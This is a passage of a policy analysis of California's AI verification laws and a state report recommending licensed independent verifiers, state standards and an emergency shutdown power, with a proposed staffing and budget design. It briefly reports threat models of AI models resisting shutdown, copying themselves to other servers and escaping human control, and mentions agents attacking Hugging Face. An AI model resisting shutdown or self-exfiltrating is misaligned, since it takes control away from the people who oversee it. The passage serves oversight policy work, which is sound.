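| 1. Who is the actor, and what is its task? | A named body, or a defined class of bodies, and a task specific enough for outsiders to see whether the actor has done it |
| 2. Does the plan fail without it? | A list of what would still work and what would stop |
| 3. Who would create it? | A founder that exists, has the legal power to act and has a reason to |
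| 4. By when? | A date for its first real work, compared with how long similar bodies took |
| 5. With what capacity? | Staff, money and access, worked out from the number and depth of its tasks |
| 6. How independent would it be? | Terms that stop the company it checks from choosing, paying, restricting, silencing or dismissing it at will |
| 7. What draws it into being? | Paying customers or a public budget, and a reason for someone to want accurate results |
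| 8. What is the fallback? | An existing actor that takes over on a stated date |
| 9. Which signposts should people watch? | Dated public events, and an observer with no stake in the plan |

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because the assessor can stop at the second one if the plan would do nearly as well without the actor. Estimates of the actor's staff and start date also mean little if nobody could found it. If the actor needs another actor that doesn't exist yet, the assessor repeats the procedure for that one. In California's case, this means assessing the agency that approves the verifiers, whoever writes the standards, and the officials who would judge a shutdown.

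### What is law and what is only a recommendation

The first of the two laws, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how AI auditors can become independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency has to write application requirements, criteria for choosing among applicants, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These procedures must take account of false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things.

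The law expressly states that no developer has to hire an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

The second law covers anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. People can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

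Later that month, Newsom issued an executive order directing state agencies to fast-track both laws and convening a group of experts to recommend further ones. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Newsom also asked the experts to consider a way to shut models off, but did not yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

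The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report that the Government Operations Agency wrote with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists Gillian Hadfield, who proposed regulatory markets, as one of the four. The recommendations are not binding until the Legislature acts on them (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

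| | Law now | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write, publish and follow their own frameworks | The state sets minimum standards |
| Status of IVOs | The state designates them | The state licenses them and can revoke a license |
| Duty to undergo checks | None | Continuing checks through training, development and deployment |
| Access to models | SB 813 grants none | Enough access for the assessment |
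| Findings | Each IVO reports yearly on its own methods and funding, and may redact | IVOs give regulators their unredacted findings |
| Choice of checker | Left to the developer | The Legislature considers letting state officials assign one |
| Emergency shutdown | No such power | An immediate order, with court review |

### The task, and what depends on it

SB 813 defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing AI risks but specifies little of what it must do for a client. An IVO's only recurring duty under the law is to report on itself each year. The recommendations describe a much fuller task, in which IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and apply them continually. Legislation would still have to specify how deep each assessment must go.

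If no IVO ever appeared, the enacted law would lose its purpose, but developers would carry on as before. The recommended scheme would lose more, though CalMatters lists several proposals in it that need no verifier. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. But the state would depend on what companies and their staff chose to tell it, with no routine outside checks.

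The proposed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, depend heavily on verifiers. The state would have the power to cap automated research and would use it once that research created a material risk of catastrophe, so someone has to recognize when that happens. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, wants IVOs to make this their first priority, according to *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of supporters' comments.

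AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, objects to the report's sentence "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign fears that it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear. It has a good point about enforcement. Checking a fixed limit, such as a maximum share of computing power for automated research, mainly requires measurement, whereas recognizing a "material risk" requires expert judgment that the state doesn't yet have. Somebody would still have to choose the limit, though, and a poor choice could also stop automated research that makes AI safer.

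### Founders and dates

The plan does fairly well on the third question. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already exist and could apply to become IVOs, and the Government Operations Agency has a legal duty to prepare for applicants.

The dates are weaker. SB 813 sets a deadline for the criteria but none for designating the first IVO, so the agency could meet its deadline without approving anyone. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027. If California then took the 20 months that Europe needed to approve its first medical device certifier, it would have its first IVO in September 2028. Newsom's fast-track order may shorten the wait.

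A compulsory scheme needs a new law. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli explains that every pending bill died when the old session ended on November 30. The new Legislature would meet for about two hours on December 7 and then break until January 4, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Newsom wanted the laws passed before then. He expected that leaving them to his successor would delay them by five or six months, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

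CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom did not name the lawmakers, but McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development. Newsom planned another order so that agencies could prepare for these laws before the Legislature passed them.

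A California law requiring developers to hire a licensed verifier could take effect before anyone holds a license. Most California bills signed in 2027 will take effect on January 1, 2028, which is also the agency's deadline for the IVO criteria. Illinois's compulsory audits begin on the same date and would compete for the same people.

### The agency and the standards behind the verifiers

In the earlier staffing estimate, assessing six developers twice a year took about 40 full-time staff. Ongoing checks during training would take more. Private IVOs could use fees from developers to hire some of these people, but the agency that supervises the IVOs has no comparable source of money.

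SB 813 contains no appropriation. Registration fees under AB 1405 will go into a dedicated fund, which the agency can spend only when the Legislature appropriates the money. The November report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, but CalMatters describes it as funding for CalCompute, a public cloud computing service, so it would not pay for licensing. The agency's existing AI work includes an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state bodies use, which is poor preparation for judging whether someone has tested a frontier model properly.

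It could ask the federal center for help, but that center is struggling too. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as a tiny office with $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The U.S. center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

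That also affects the standards. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets: minimum standards for compliance with California law, and advanced standards to reward systems that went well beyond it. The enacted text has no commission and instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The November report recommends binding state standards that refer to national and international ones, so the quality of California's rules would depend partly on bodies outside the state's control.

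Business opponents made a related objection to AB 1405. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an earlier draft was "premature" because nobody had agreed on objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reported. She warned that a registry without such standards would lead to audits of questionable quality. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for audits, but New York City's experience supports the warning. Lawmakers later moved the registry's start from 2027 to 2029, which gives the agency time to write standards but does not fund the work.

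### Whether a verifier could afford to be critical

SB 813 lets developers choose an IVO, and the IVO may accept payment from them at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant can reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. Nothing in the law stops a developer from dropping an IVO after a critical report.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the work continues. The pressure exists even though METR takes no money from the companies. The limits on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit also loosened as AB 1405 moved through the Legislature. One draft barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting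 a job there during the audit.

State assignment of auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, would help most, but the report only recommends considering it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who calls the report excellent, finds it encouraging that the report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays verifiers. This avoids a hasty decision on hard questions, but if a bill also leaves them open, developers will continue to choose their own verifiers.

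Two other recommendations would make verifiers more independent. One would require IVOs to send unredacted findings to regulators, so a company could not keep a bad result from the state, although the public might still see little. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another supporter, says the report also calls for mandatory embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI could then no longer end such access altogether, but they could still replace a strict evaluator unless the state made the choice.

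The agency also needs protection from political pressure. Sources told the Associated Press that officials at the federal center recently had to start reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the center's findings could be softened to suit the industry. California's agency answers to the governor, so a future governor could apply similar pressure.

### Why a developer would hire one

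At present, developers' main incentive to get audited is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. For a developer that expects a lawsuit with $500 million at stake, a $1 million audit would pay for itself if it raised the chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points. California has made the threat of lawsuits more credible by suing OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

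However, a developer that buys an audit for this reason wants a favorable one, so it has no reason to hire a strict auditor that might give the other side evidence. A legal duty would not change this incentive.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, praises the November report as an endorsement of IVOs and wants governments to make them mandatory. Becerra promises to put independent verification into law. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer responded more generally, welcoming progress on independent evaluation without committing the company to any of the proposals.

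### Officials who could judge a shutdown

Under the proposed shutdown power, as UA.News describes it, officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate. Saxena explains in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the power is meant for cases in which a developer cannot or will not contain the danger itself.

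Somebody has to weigh the evidence before ordering a developer to stop a model. California law counts an event as catastrophic if it could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. Suppose that stopping a widely used model for a week would cost its developer and customers $200 million and would certainly prevent any $1 billion loss that would otherwise occur. The order is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 20 percent. Officials might have a few hours to decide whether the chance is 10 percent or 40 percent, using technical evidence that the developer disputes.

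UA.News and CalMatters both refer to "state officials" here, without naming an office. The Office of Emergency Services is used to acting quickly, but experience with fires and earthquakes doesn't prepare its staff to read a model's logs. Whoever decides would need AI experts on call day and night.

The power also depends on companies preparing for its use. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would draw up plans with their cloud providers to stop training, disable AI agents and cut off access. Independent technical bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The article also says the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to stop.

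The shutdown power is therefore a limited fallback if there are no verifiers. Without them, officials would learn of a danger mainly from the developer or a whistleblower, and perhaps nobody would have tested the shutdown plan. The Attorney General could still sue, but usually only after the harm had occurred.

### Rewriting the weakest dependency

The Government Operations Agency is the weakest part of the scheme. It might have to approve verifiers, write or adopt standards, assign an IVO to each developer, read unredacted findings and advise on a shutdown. The two September laws do not guarantee it funding for any of this. Private verifiers are scarce, but several already exist and have funders.

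Some invented probabilities illustrate why the agency deserves attention first. Suppose the chance that the Legislature makes verification compulsory is 0.7. Suppose also that, if all earlier steps succeed, the chance is 0.4 that the agency can license and supervise IVOs, 0.6 that the IVOs recruit enough people, and 0.9 that developers give them access. The scheme then has about a 0.15 chance of working. Making the law certain would raise this only to about 0.22, while doubling the agency's chance of success would raise it to about 0.30.

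The version below specifies this actor. Its figures, and its dates apart from the deadline in SB 813, are illustrative.

| | As enacted | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | The Government Operations Agency receives new duties | The Legislature creates a verification office inside the agency, in the same bill that makes verification compulsory |
| Task | Write criteria and procedures for IVOs | License IVOs, assign one to each developer, repeat a sample of their tests and receive unredacted findings |
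| Staff | Unspecified | 30 people: 18 assessors, six licensing staff and six emergency specialists |
| Budget | No appropriation in SB 813 | $12 million a year from fees of $2 million on each of six developers; the state advances the first year's money |
| Start date | Criteria by January 1, 2028; no date for a first IVO | Office opens July 1, 2027; first licenses by July 1, 2028; compulsory verification from January 1, 2029 |
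| Fallback | None | If licensed IVOs cannot produce 12 assessments a year by October 1, 2028, the office assesses the two developers with the most capable models, and the others undergo simpler audits |
| Signposts | None | Funding, hiring, licensing and capacity targets, which the State Auditor checks |

The budget allows $9 million for staff, or $300,000 each, including benefits and office costs. The other $3 million pays for computing and secure storage. Fees would go directly to the office, and its director would serve a fixed term, to limit interference from legislators and the governor.

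The fallback determines the number of assessors. Examining two developers twice a year, at 40 person-months each time, takes 160 person-months a year. Eighteen people who spend three-quarters of their time on assessments can supply 162. Once enough IVOs have licenses, the same people can repeat parts of the IVOs' work. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes just over four people working about 40 hours each, so the six emergency specialists can keep one person on duty at all times, with some allowance for leave.

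The first signpost is Becerra's budget proposal, due by January 10, 2027, which should include the advance. The Legislature should have passed the bill by July 2027, and the office should have published its criteria and hired at least 12 assessors by January 1, 2028. The State Auditor would count licensed capacity on October 1, 2028, leaving three months to activate the fallback. Another signpost is the FRONTIER Act in Congress. If it overrode the state's verification duty, the office could help its IVOs apply for federal licenses, and its emergency specialists could still support shutdown decisions if state law allowed them.

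The office can open in July 2027 only if the bill takes effect immediately, which in California requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. SB 813 passed its final Senate vote by 37 to 0, but a law that charges developers $2 million a year will meet more resistance. If the bill passed without that majority, the office would open on January 1, 2028, and its later dates would slip by about six months. Newsom's planned order could recover some of that time by letting the agency draft criteria and job descriptions in advance.

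Hiring would remain difficult. METR's top advertised salary is far more than this budget could pay most assessors, and the bill would probably have to exempt the office from normal state pay scales. If the office found only 12 assessors, they could supply 108 person-months a year, enough to examine one developer twice. The office should therefore start with the developer whose models are most capable.
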